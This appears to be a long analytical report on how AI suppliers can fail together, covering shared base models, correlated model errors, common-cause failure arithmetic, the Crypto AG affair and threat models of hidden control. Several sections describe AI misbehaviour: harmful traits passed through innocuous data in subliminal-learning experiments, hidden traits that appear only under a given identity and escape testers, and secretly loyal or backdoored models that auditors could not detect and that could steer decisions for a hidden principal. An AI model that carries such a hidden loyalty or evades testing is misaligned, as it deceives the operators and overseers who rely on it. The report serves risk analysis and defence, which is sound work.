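A company that builds on another's model expects the model's abilities to survive further training. Cursor's researchers compared possible base models by how well each predicted the company's own code, how much it knew about programming and how well it kept track of changing information. They also gave copies of a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family three different amounts of extra training on code, then put each copy through the same reinforcement learning. Copies that predicted code better before the reinforcement learning received higher rewards after it.

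Faults that make two suppliers err together may persist in the same way, although this experiment measured only ability.

Traits can also pass between models through data unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect "subliminal learning" in a paper of that name. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student's training data did not include the instruction. The student, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

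A harmful trait passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions because of its training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

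The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, but both started from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the shared base matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in them, Δ. This changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. The student now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

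Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The answer is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. A student with a different base has a different J, so the argument fails. The theorem covers only small steps and does not establish how far the student moves, so the trait it picks up may be too weak to notice.

Later work found the effect to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset, mainly on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but it depended on the size of the add-on. A love of cats transferred best with a small add-on, and a love of eagles with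 one eight times as large. The effect weakened if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the opening instruction that gives a model its identity. The figures below are for a student model whose teacher had a preference for wolves, and the add-on was the same size throughout. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers.

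| Identity given in training | Identity given in the test | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | None | 13.0% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

Safety testers could easily miss a trait of this kind. A tester who called the second student "Qwen" would rarely see it mention wolves, even though it would talk mostly about wolves to customers who used it as "ChatGPT".

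Nief and colleagues call the effect an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That conclusion is best supported for open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so outsiders cannot check whether it uses something like LoRA.

C's model already inherits B's traits through the weights. Subliminal learning matters more if C trains its model on the outputs of another model descended from B and relies on a filter to remove anything harmful.

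### How many models share a few bases

Several counts suggest that developers have built a great many models from a few families of open models. Alibaba announced in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt and colleagues (2025), reports that 63 per cent of the new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

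In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that related models resemble one another in the details their developers publish about them, and that two models with the same parent tend to be more alike than a parent and its child. Descendants also often carry looser licences than their ancestors allow. An attribution clause like Kimi's can therefore disappear after a generation or two, and the name of the base model may disappear too.

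These counts are a poor guide to what buyers use. They give a student's experiment the same weight as a product with a million customers, and many uploads are only compressed copies of another model. The trees rely on what developers choose to declare. Cursor offers Composer only through its own products, so a search of Hugging Face would not have found it among Kimi's descendants. The counts leave out closed models, whose ancestry developers rarely publish. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many commercial products share a base model.

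### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A company that relies on a hosted model can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to the model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

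The notice period was 76 days, the longest the contract permitted. OpenAI then reportedly extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Ehsan. In early December, OpenAI made a new deal with SpaceX and kept its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The sale left customers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor unsure for three months whether they would keep them.

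A host can also change a model without withdrawing it. Cursor trains Composer on customers' reactions and updates it several times a day, so a utility that tested such a model in the morning could be using a different version by the afternoon.

Moonshot cannot do either of these things to a copy of Kimi K2.5 that someone else has downloaded, nor can it repair the copy. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw in the weights, it could publish a corrected version, but every company that had built on the old one would have to redo its own training or find another fix. The supplier of a hosted model could correct or introduce a flaw for everyone at once.

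Many products fall between the two. Composer 2 started from open weights, but Cursor trained and ran it on Fireworks' machines. Fireworks could have stopped that service, but Cursor could then have moved the model to another host. However, a company can only use the weights if it has the means to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and few utilities own computers that could run a model that large. When C promises that it can keep working without B, the operator should ask whether C has both a copy of the weights and somewhere to run them.

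### Why a Chinese base does not imply Chinese control

Cursor built Composer on Kimi, a model from Moonshot, in which Alibaba has invested. VentureBeat described the popular coding tool as running on "a model backed by Alibaba". The investment gives neither Alibaba nor Moonshot a vote at Cursor, a seat on its board or access to Cursor's modified copy of Kimi. Building on a company's model is not evidence that the company is in control. Cursor sold itself to SpaceX five months after the launch, and the two are now training a much larger model from scratch.

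A company that wanted a large base for a coding model also had ordinary reasons to choose Kimi, whoever its shareholders were. According to VentureBeat's comparison with the Western open models available in March 2026, Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model indefinitely, and Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion weights. OpenAI's largest open model used only 5.1 billion weights at each step, compared with 32 billion for Kimi.

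A licence can give a developer some power over the companies that build on its work. Moonshot tightened its licence terms when it released Kimi K3. A business that sells access to models must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group earns more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot could ask for a lot in return, especially from a host whose customers want K3. This might amount to material influence in some cases, but the evidence would be in the agreement, and an American developer could write the same clause.

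The makers of a base model can also train something harmful into it, such as a political slant or a hidden response to certain words, so the weights are worth testing even if everyone at the company using them is trustworthy. This differs from control because the maker cannot send new instructions to a downloaded copy. A buyer would have more to worry about if Moonshot hosted the model itself, because it could change the model later and might see customers' questions.

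A grid operator that banned Chinese base models would avoid whatever was in their weights. But if its suppliers all switched to the same American base model, they would be no more independent of one another than before.

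## Why several suppliers can fail together

A grid operator that buys from three suppliers needs to know how often they will be wrong at the same time. The suppliers may share an owner, a base model or a cloud company, but even suppliers with none of these links can make the same mistakes. Even a small overlap in their errors removes much of the benefit of having three.

### What a majority vote is worth

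Suppose each of the operator's three systems gives the wrong verdict on 1 per cent of proposed switching steps, and their errors are independent. A given pair is wrong while the third system is right in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 of cases. There are three such pairs, and all three systems are wrong in 0.01³ of cases. The probability that the majority is wrong is therefore

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

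or about 0.03 per cent. If all their errors have the same cause, the three systems are always wrong together and the majority errs in 1 per cent of cases, some 34 times as often. The operator has then paid for three systems and gained nothing over one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's errors have a common cause. Each system errs for the shared reason in 0.1 per cent of cases and independently in 0.9 per cent. The shared errors always make the majority wrong, and independent errors that happen to coincide make it wrong in about another 0.02 per cent of cases. The majority is therefore wrong in about 0.12 per cent of cases, and the shared errors account for four-fifths of them.

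| Share of each system's errors with a common cause | Wrong majority decisions per million, if each system errs in 1% of cases | The same, if each errs in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 3 |
| 1% | 392 | 13 |
| 10% | 1,241 | 102 |
| 50% | 5,074 | 501 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Overlap matters more as the systems improve. Cutting each system's error rate tenfold reduces the majority's mistakes a hundredfold if errors are independent, but only twelvefold if a tenth of the errors have a common cause. This is because the chance of independent errors coinciding falls with the square of the error rate, while shared errors fall only in proportion to it.

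### The beta-factor model

Engineers call the failure of several components for the same reason a common-cause failure. The middle case above uses one of the oldest methods of estimating its probability, the beta-factor model. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt it to the digital controls of nuclear plants. The model splits a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts:

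Q_shared = βQ  and  Q_own = (1 − β)Q

Here β is the fraction of the component's failures that have a common cause. A system that fails when any two of its three components fail has a failure probability of roughly 3(Q_own)² + Q_shared.

The basic model assumes that a common cause affects every component in the group, but in the grid B shares an owner with A and a model with C. Shorthill and colleagues therefore use a modified version in which a component can belong to several groups, each with its own beta. Suppose the owner of A and B has one team install both systems' updates to save money, and that this team's mistakes cause a tenth of each system's errors. The shared model causes a tenth of B's errors and a tenth of C's. Either pair can outvote the third system, so the two shared causes contribute 0.1 per cent each. Coincidences bring the total to about 0.22 per cent, nearly twice the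 figure for one cause that affects all three. This total covers only honest mistakes, and an owner could also make A and B fail together deliberately.

Where components have a long history, engineers estimate these fractions from records. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of failure reports from US nuclear plants. Suppose the records for pairs of pumps show 18 events in which only one pump failed and two in which both did. Both pumps failed in 2 of the 20 events, so the fraction of events, known as an alpha factor, is 10 per cent. Those two events account for four of the 22 pump failures, so β is about 18 per cent. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, prefers alpha factors because rigorous estimates of β are hard to obtain.

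New software has no such history, so Shorthill and colleagues have an analyst grade eight features that defend it against common causes, including diversity, testing and the staff's understanding of the system. Each grade carries a number of points, and the total divided by a constant gives β. The original scale for hardware stops at 0.3, but they raised the limit for software to 0.999 because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. They also gave more weight to diversity. An older method multiplies 19 scores together, which can make a system look much safer than it is. If 18 defences are almost useless, at 0.99 each, and one scores 0.1, β is only 0.083.

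The 10 per cent used for the grid is therefore illustrative. An analyst would probably choose a higher figure for B and C, because C's model started as a copy of B's.

### Errors shared by different developers

AI models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

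Kim and colleagues found that having different developers did little to stop models making the same errors. They used a regression to separate the effect of sharing a developer from that of accuracy. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, and if two models from different companies were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the expected agreement rose to about 74 per cent. On Hugging Face, the starting figure was 40 per cent, and having the same developer added about 7 points and having the same base architecture about 8.

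Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stood out for giving the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer considering both models would have good reason to ask whether they share an origin, though the match does not prove that they do.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. A verdict on a switching step is either yes or no, so two systems that are both wrong always agree, and the operator needs to know how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that takes all the questions into account:

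k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions if their errors are independent. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, k is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect how confident each model was.

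They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for real differences in accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

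It may help to choose models by how much they differ instead of by company name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through a file-compression program. Two texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. Pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the link was modest. In majority votes, groups of five models chosen by this method gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. A buyer could use the method without access to anyone's weights, but the improvement is tiny compared with what independent errors would bring.

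### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have long tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and using the majority output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the idea by asking 27 students to write the same missile-launch program independently. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

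In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies. They obtained 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests, then ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

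Some of the other failures came from an ambiguity in the instructions, so the customer can be the common cause. If the grid operator gives A, B and C a switching manual that contains an error, all three may repeat it, however different their models are.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority of their members shared the same fault.

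Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 models on 224 problems. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five. Groups that mixed different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model.

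### Hard cases

In that study, two-thirds of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary inputs. The share rose to 72 per cent on unusual inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allowed. This is a problem for a grid operator, which most needs a second opinion during a storm or a rare equipment fault.

Systems can make many of the same errors simply because some steps are hard. Suppose that 1 per cent of switching steps are hard, and that each of the three systems gets half of these wrong, independently of the others. On the remaining steps each is wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time, so its overall error rate is still 1 per cent. The majority will be wrong on half of the hard steps, which brings its total error rate to about 0.51 per cent. That is 17 times the figure in the first calculation, although the systems share no owner, model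 or supplier.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that claims of excessive agreement depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Under a baseline that allowed for hard steps, the three systems in this example would count as independent. The choice of baseline matters to anyone investigating why models agree, or whether developers are copying one another, but not to the operator, whose vote fails in 0.51 per cent of cases either way.

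A poor baseline can also exaggerate a result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast probability, so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. If yes and no were equally likely, two people guessing independently, typically within 20 points of 50 per cent, would make errors with a correlation of about 0.86. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that the models produce similar forecasts.

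### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail at once when something unexpected happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

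In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second, even though an independent ranking might have found someone better.

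The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a better candidate is then more likely to remain.

Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet both firms would make better hires on average if neither used it.

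The proof looks for the point at which a firm is indifferent between the two methods. Let U_A and U_H be the expected value of the first hire with the algorithm and with a human evaluator. For the second hire, U_AH is the expected value if the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a human, and the other pairs of letters follow the same pattern. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm is indifferent when

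U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

The first condition ensures that this happens only once the algorithm is more accurate than the humans. The second condition means that U_AH is less than U_HH, so

U_A + U_AA < U_H + U_HH

The left side is the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm, and the right side is the total when neither does. If the algorithm were slightly more accurate, both firms would strictly prefer to use it, but together they would be worse off than if neither did. Each firm ignores the harm it does to its rival by taking a better candidate.

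The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would send the two best candidates to the two firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a more general version of this hiring problem, with any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that firms acting in their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total value, as long as each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If the sources are systematically biased, the loss can be much larger.

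The theorem also depends on firms competing for the same candidates, so it applies better to lenders choosing borrowers than to a grid operator checking switching steps. But utilities can harm one another in a similar way. Each may improve its own record by adopting the most accurate model, without considering that its neighbours use the same one. If the model fails for all of them in the same storm, they may have no electricity to spare for one another.

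### The Cloudflare outage

Suppliers can also fail at the same time because of a company that has nothing to do with their models. Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up traffic and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025, a fault in that network made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users at the same time, along with the social network X and many other sites. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separately trained models, but both relied on Cloudflare to deliver their websites.

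Cloudflare traced the outage to a routine change in a database. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to recognise automated visitors. The software that handled traffic had a limit on the file's size and crashed when the larger version arrived. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to machines across its whole network, so having many data centres did not help. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

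Cen and colleagues warn that a chokepoint in the AI supply chain can turn a local fault into a system-wide one, which fits what happened that day. A customer who paid for both chatbots in case one failed could have lost access to both, and checking each company's shareholders and base model would not have revealed the risk.

The grid operator would notice an outage and could return to manual switching if it still had trained staff. If two systems instead approved the same dangerous step, both would appear to be working, and the operator would have no obvious sign of a problem.

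### One good supplier or three weak ones

If suppliers share so many errors, a buyer might sometimes do better to choose the best one and test it thoroughly. For example, if three systems each err in 5 per cent of cases and share a tenth of their errors, the majority will be wrong in about 1.1 per cent of cases. One system with an error rate of 1 per cent would be cheaper to run and slightly safer.

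Adding weak suppliers to a strong one can even make the results worse. Suppose an operator takes the majority answer from three systems that err independently, one in 0.1 per cent of cases and the other two in 5 per cent each. The two weak systems will sometimes outvote the strong one when it is right, so the majority errs in about 0.26 per cent of cases, and the operator would be better off using the strong system alone.

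The study by Nogueira and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Five programs from the same model had an average reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for five from a mixture of models, although the same-model groups gained less from voting. The same-model groups were probably more reliable because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial tests, so more of these groups came from strong models.

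Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that faults may be easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm. They accept that several equally good algorithms contain more information than one, but point out that a single product could combine them all. It is unclear whether this would be practical, and the buyer would depend on whoever ran the combined product.

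The main difficulty is knowing whether the one supplier is good enough. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues passed their first 200 tests, but 21 of them failed at least once in the million that followed. Even 3,000 tests without an error would show only that the true error rate was probably below 0.1 per cent for cases like those in the tests. The operator can't get a thousand rare storms to test the system on. Accuracy also won't keep the system running if its only supplier goes bankrupt or loses its cloud service.

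A grid operator might sensibly pair one strong AI system with a different kind of check, such as a conventional program that calculates the load on each line and blocks any step that would exceed its limit. Such a program can have bugs too, but it is unlikely to miss the same errors as a language model. The operator would still need a second supplier or trained staff in case the AI system stops working.

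## How a hidden controller could use several developers at once

Suppliers that share a base model or a cloud company can fail together by accident. Someone who secretly controlled two of them could make them fail together on purpose, and could choose the moment. The argument that this might cause a catastrophe has five steps:

1. Critical systems come to rely on AI so heavily that losing it, or acting on bad answers from it, would do severe harm.
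2. Buyers spread the risk over several suppliers.
3. One party secretly controls more than one of those suppliers.
4. That party can withhold service, extract information or steer decisions in several places at once.
5. The safeguards fail, because the people who designed them assumed that the suppliers were independent.

The argument depends on every step being true, and some steps have much more support than others. Reliance on AI is clearly growing, and armed forces already use AI models on classified networks and in military targeting. Buyers may also spread the risk without planning to. If a power grid uses only supplier A and the region's water company uses only supplier B, neither has a backup, but a government that counts the suppliers may conclude that no single company could stop both services. Secret control of several suppliers has the least evidence, with no known case among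 the leading AI developers.

### What the owner of A and B could do

In the grid example, the hidden owner of A and B could order both companies to switch off their systems in the same hour. C cannot carry a vote alone, so the control room would have to go back to manual switching. The damage would be worse if the owner waited for a storm and had customers in several neighbouring grids. But the shutdown would be obvious to everyone, and investigators would ask why two apparently unrelated companies had stopped at the same time, so the owner could probably do this only once.

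Extracting information is much harder to notice and could go on for years, because nothing stops working. Suppose A also works for a hospital group and B for a payment network. Each customer has given its supplier only the information the job requires, but the owner can combine it. The owner might learn which substation feeds the payment network's data centre, and on which days its backup line is out for repair.

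The owner could also have A propose a dangerous switching step and B approve it. Investigators reading the logs would see two competing systems agree, and might conclude that the step had looked reasonable. They could also explain the error innocently, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes without anyone intending it. Steering is the hardest of these abuses to arrange, because someone has to change how both systems behave without colleagues or customers finding out.

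### Crypto AG

The closest historical case involved extracting information through Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. According to Crypto Museum's history *Operation RUBICON*, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each held half of the shares from 12 June 1970. They rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, and the CIA became the sole owner in June 1994.

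American influence began long before the purchase. In January 1950 the US codebreaker William Friedman proposed to Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded the company, that he sell only machines the United States could break. US officials turned down the draft agreement, but the two sides reached an unwritten understanding and reviewed it several times. Hagelin sometimes broke it. In 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he covertly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list.

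Buying the company gave the agencies firmer control than an understanding with its owner. A customer who identified Hagelin as the owner in 1957 would still have learned nothing about the Americans. Even identifying him would have been difficult, because a Liechtenstein law firm had set up the shareholding in a way that hid the owner from outsiders. The arrangement was originally meant to save tax.

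Daily Sabah (2020), relaying the first press reports, reported about 120 customer countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. *Operation Rubicon*, by the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives a more cautious figure of over sixty. India and Pakistan have fought several wars with each other, and the same two agencies had a way to read both countries' secret messages.

Iran put the secret at risk in 1992 when it arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months. Bühler did not know who owned his employer. According to Crypto Museum's *The Hans Bühler Affair*, he died in July 2018 without learning the full story.

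Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG's ownership in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without finding out who owned it. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993, and it collected technical details so that it could break the weak machines' encryption itself. It told neither the defence minister nor the GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees it. The committee established this in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the committee's findings into English, adds that only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew. No defence minister learned of it until August 2019.

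A joint investigation by the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television revealed the full story in February 2020, as DW reported. Crypto AG had already closed. Crypto Museum dates its dissolution to 2019, while Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* puts its liquidation in 2018. The Baltimore Sun had reported parts of the story in a December 1995 article on the rigged machines, yet the operation continued.

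### Omnisec and other competitors

A customer who distrusted Crypto AG could have turned to Omnisec, a Swiss competitor that existed from 1987 to 2018. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec had sold weakened devices too. Its customers included Swiss federal agencies, the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS.

The GPDel concluded that Crypto AG, by contrast, had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities. It attributed this in large part to the authorities' ability to inspect the machines and influence their design. A Swiss agency that moved from Crypto AG to Omnisec to escape foreign spying could therefore have replaced a secure machine with a weak one.

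These reports do not establish who owned Omnisec, so they are not evidence that the CIA secretly owned two competitors. There is better evidence that intelligence agencies influenced several manufacturers without owning them. In 2007 Swiss officials gave the GPDel a fact sheet stating that many makers of encryption devices, at the urging of the United States and some of its allies, built weaknesses into the devices they sold to some customers. Crypto Museum has also reported, based on German intelligence documents, that the BND had influence over another manufacturer, Mils Electronic. In the 1990s, the same few agencies might have had influence over all three suppliers a buyer was comparing.

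### What carries over to AI

Crypto AG's customers could not see that the encryption was weak, and a grid operator that rents a closed AI model is in much the same position. The Swiss authorities were safer because they could examine what they bought. Crypto AG's nationality also did not reliably show who controlled it. Governments bought from Switzerland partly because it was neutral, which made a Swiss company especially useful to the CIA.

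In some ways an AI supplier would give a hidden owner more power. The two agencies still had to intercept messages before they could read them, whereas customers of a hosted model send their data straight to the company that runs it. Unlike an encryption machine, an AI system may also act by itself, for example by opening and closing switches, and its supplier can change it after the sale.

Other differences make hidden control of an AI developer harder to keep secret. Millions of people use the leading AI models and many researchers test them for odd behaviour, whereas few outsiders ever handled a diplomatic encryption machine. Crypto AG was also a fairly small business that could fund itself without the outside investors that a leading AI developer needs.

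The agencies wanted Crypto AG's machines to work reliably for decades, because customers whose machines broke down would have switched to another supplier. The case is therefore strong evidence that a hidden owner can extract information from many governments for a long time, but weak evidence that one could disable critical systems or steer decisions.

### Secret loyalties

Steering requires a model that serves its hidden controller while seeming to serve the customer. Researchers call this a secret loyalty to a principal, the person or organisation that benefits. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts it with simpler tampering that makes a model take one fixed action when it receives a certain signal. A secretly loyal model may have only a general goal, such as advancing the principal's interests, and work out for itself how to pursue it.

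The idea became prominent through *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They note that people who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI systems do those people's jobs, that check may disappear. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only the head of state. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. Or someone could give AI systems a loyalty hidden from the army or ministry that later adopts them.

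Kwon and colleagues address the last possibility in a 2026 research agenda, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they classify loyalties by when a model acts on them and how much it decides for itself. At one extreme, B's system might approve a single dangerous step under one rare condition. At the other, it might look for any chance to help its owner, such as in maintenance schedules, incident reports or advice on which supplier to hire.

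So far the evidence covers mainly narrow secret loyalties. Researchers have trained these into open-weight models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to detect the loyalties. It is not yet known whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods. The nearest thing to a real case is xAI's Grok 4, which users caught in July 2025 looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some politically sensitive questions. The company said it had not intended this. If that is true, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, because the definition requires someone to have caused it deliberately.

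Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that a catastrophe would require a model that pursues the principal's interests as the principal intended, hides this from its developer, and is capable enough and well enough placed to do serious harm. Banerjee thinks developers have met the first condition or soon will, and expects the third to follow once AI can do AI research without human help. Concealment is the least certain, because developers can watch a model far more closely than a government can watch a human spy.

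If C copied its base model from B, and B's model already had a secret loyalty, some of that loyalty might survive C's own training. The owner could then influence all three of the operator's systems while controlling only two of the companies.

### Why the usual advice would fail

Kwon and colleagues advise governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems under test. Both recommendations make sense if somebody has tampered with one developer's model. Banerjee supports the first by arguing that a secret loyalty exists only where a principal has created it, and that one principal is unlikely to get into every leading company. If Anthropic's model has a secret loyalty, OpenAI's probably does not have the same one, so a government can have the two check each other's work.

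Cross-checking models from different developers depends on the developers being independent, and hidden common control removes that independence. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three developers separately has a 5 per cent chance of selling a secretly loyal model. The chance that at least two do so is about 0.7 per cent, and those models would probably serve different people. Now add a 2 per cent chance that one party controls two of the developers and has given both models the same loyalty. This is nearly three times as likely as the coincidence, and it is more dangerous because the two models would cooperate. Even a small chance of common control can therefore outweigh the risk of coincidence.

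Banerjee recognises that cross-checking would fail if one party compromised every leading developer, and recommends better security, logging and monitoring to prevent it. Those measures work best against intruders, but an owner can give instructions through managers who are entitled to give them. Logs would help only if someone outside that chain of command could read them. The grid's owner would also need to control only two of the three suppliers.

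Independent evaluation tools can fail in the same way. Suppose the operator has A, B and C tested by D, a specialist company that sells no models of its own. If the owner of A and B also secretly controls D, the operator is no safer despite following the advice exactly. D could leave out the tests that A and B would fail, without falsifying any results. A testing company also needs much less money than a developer, so a hidden owner could buy one or set one up more cheaply.

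The advice still protects a government against a single compromised vendor, which is probably the more common danger. To protect against a hidden owner as well, the government would have to find out who controls its vendors and testers.

### Could so many people keep the secret?

The risk that one of a large AI developer's thousands of employees will talk to a journalist is less of an obstacle to hidden control than it seems. Crypto AG is direct evidence of this. Dobson and colleagues write that only a select few knew about the new ownership, and that even the company's employees did not know. Bühler sold the machines for years without realising whom he worked for.

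How many people must know also depends on what the owner wants. Engineers at A and B could each shut down a service on a manager's orders without learning that both orders came from the same owner. But secretly changing a model's behavior would require at least some of the people involved to understand what they were doing. Crypto AG is a partial precedent, since a few insiders knew that the encryption was weak. There may be fewer human witnesses in the future if AI takes over more of the developers' research.

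Crypto AG alone isn't enough to estimate how often hidden ownership stays secret for long. People still discuss it because it went on for so long, while similar schemes that collapsed after a year may have left little trace.

### What a minority investor cannot do

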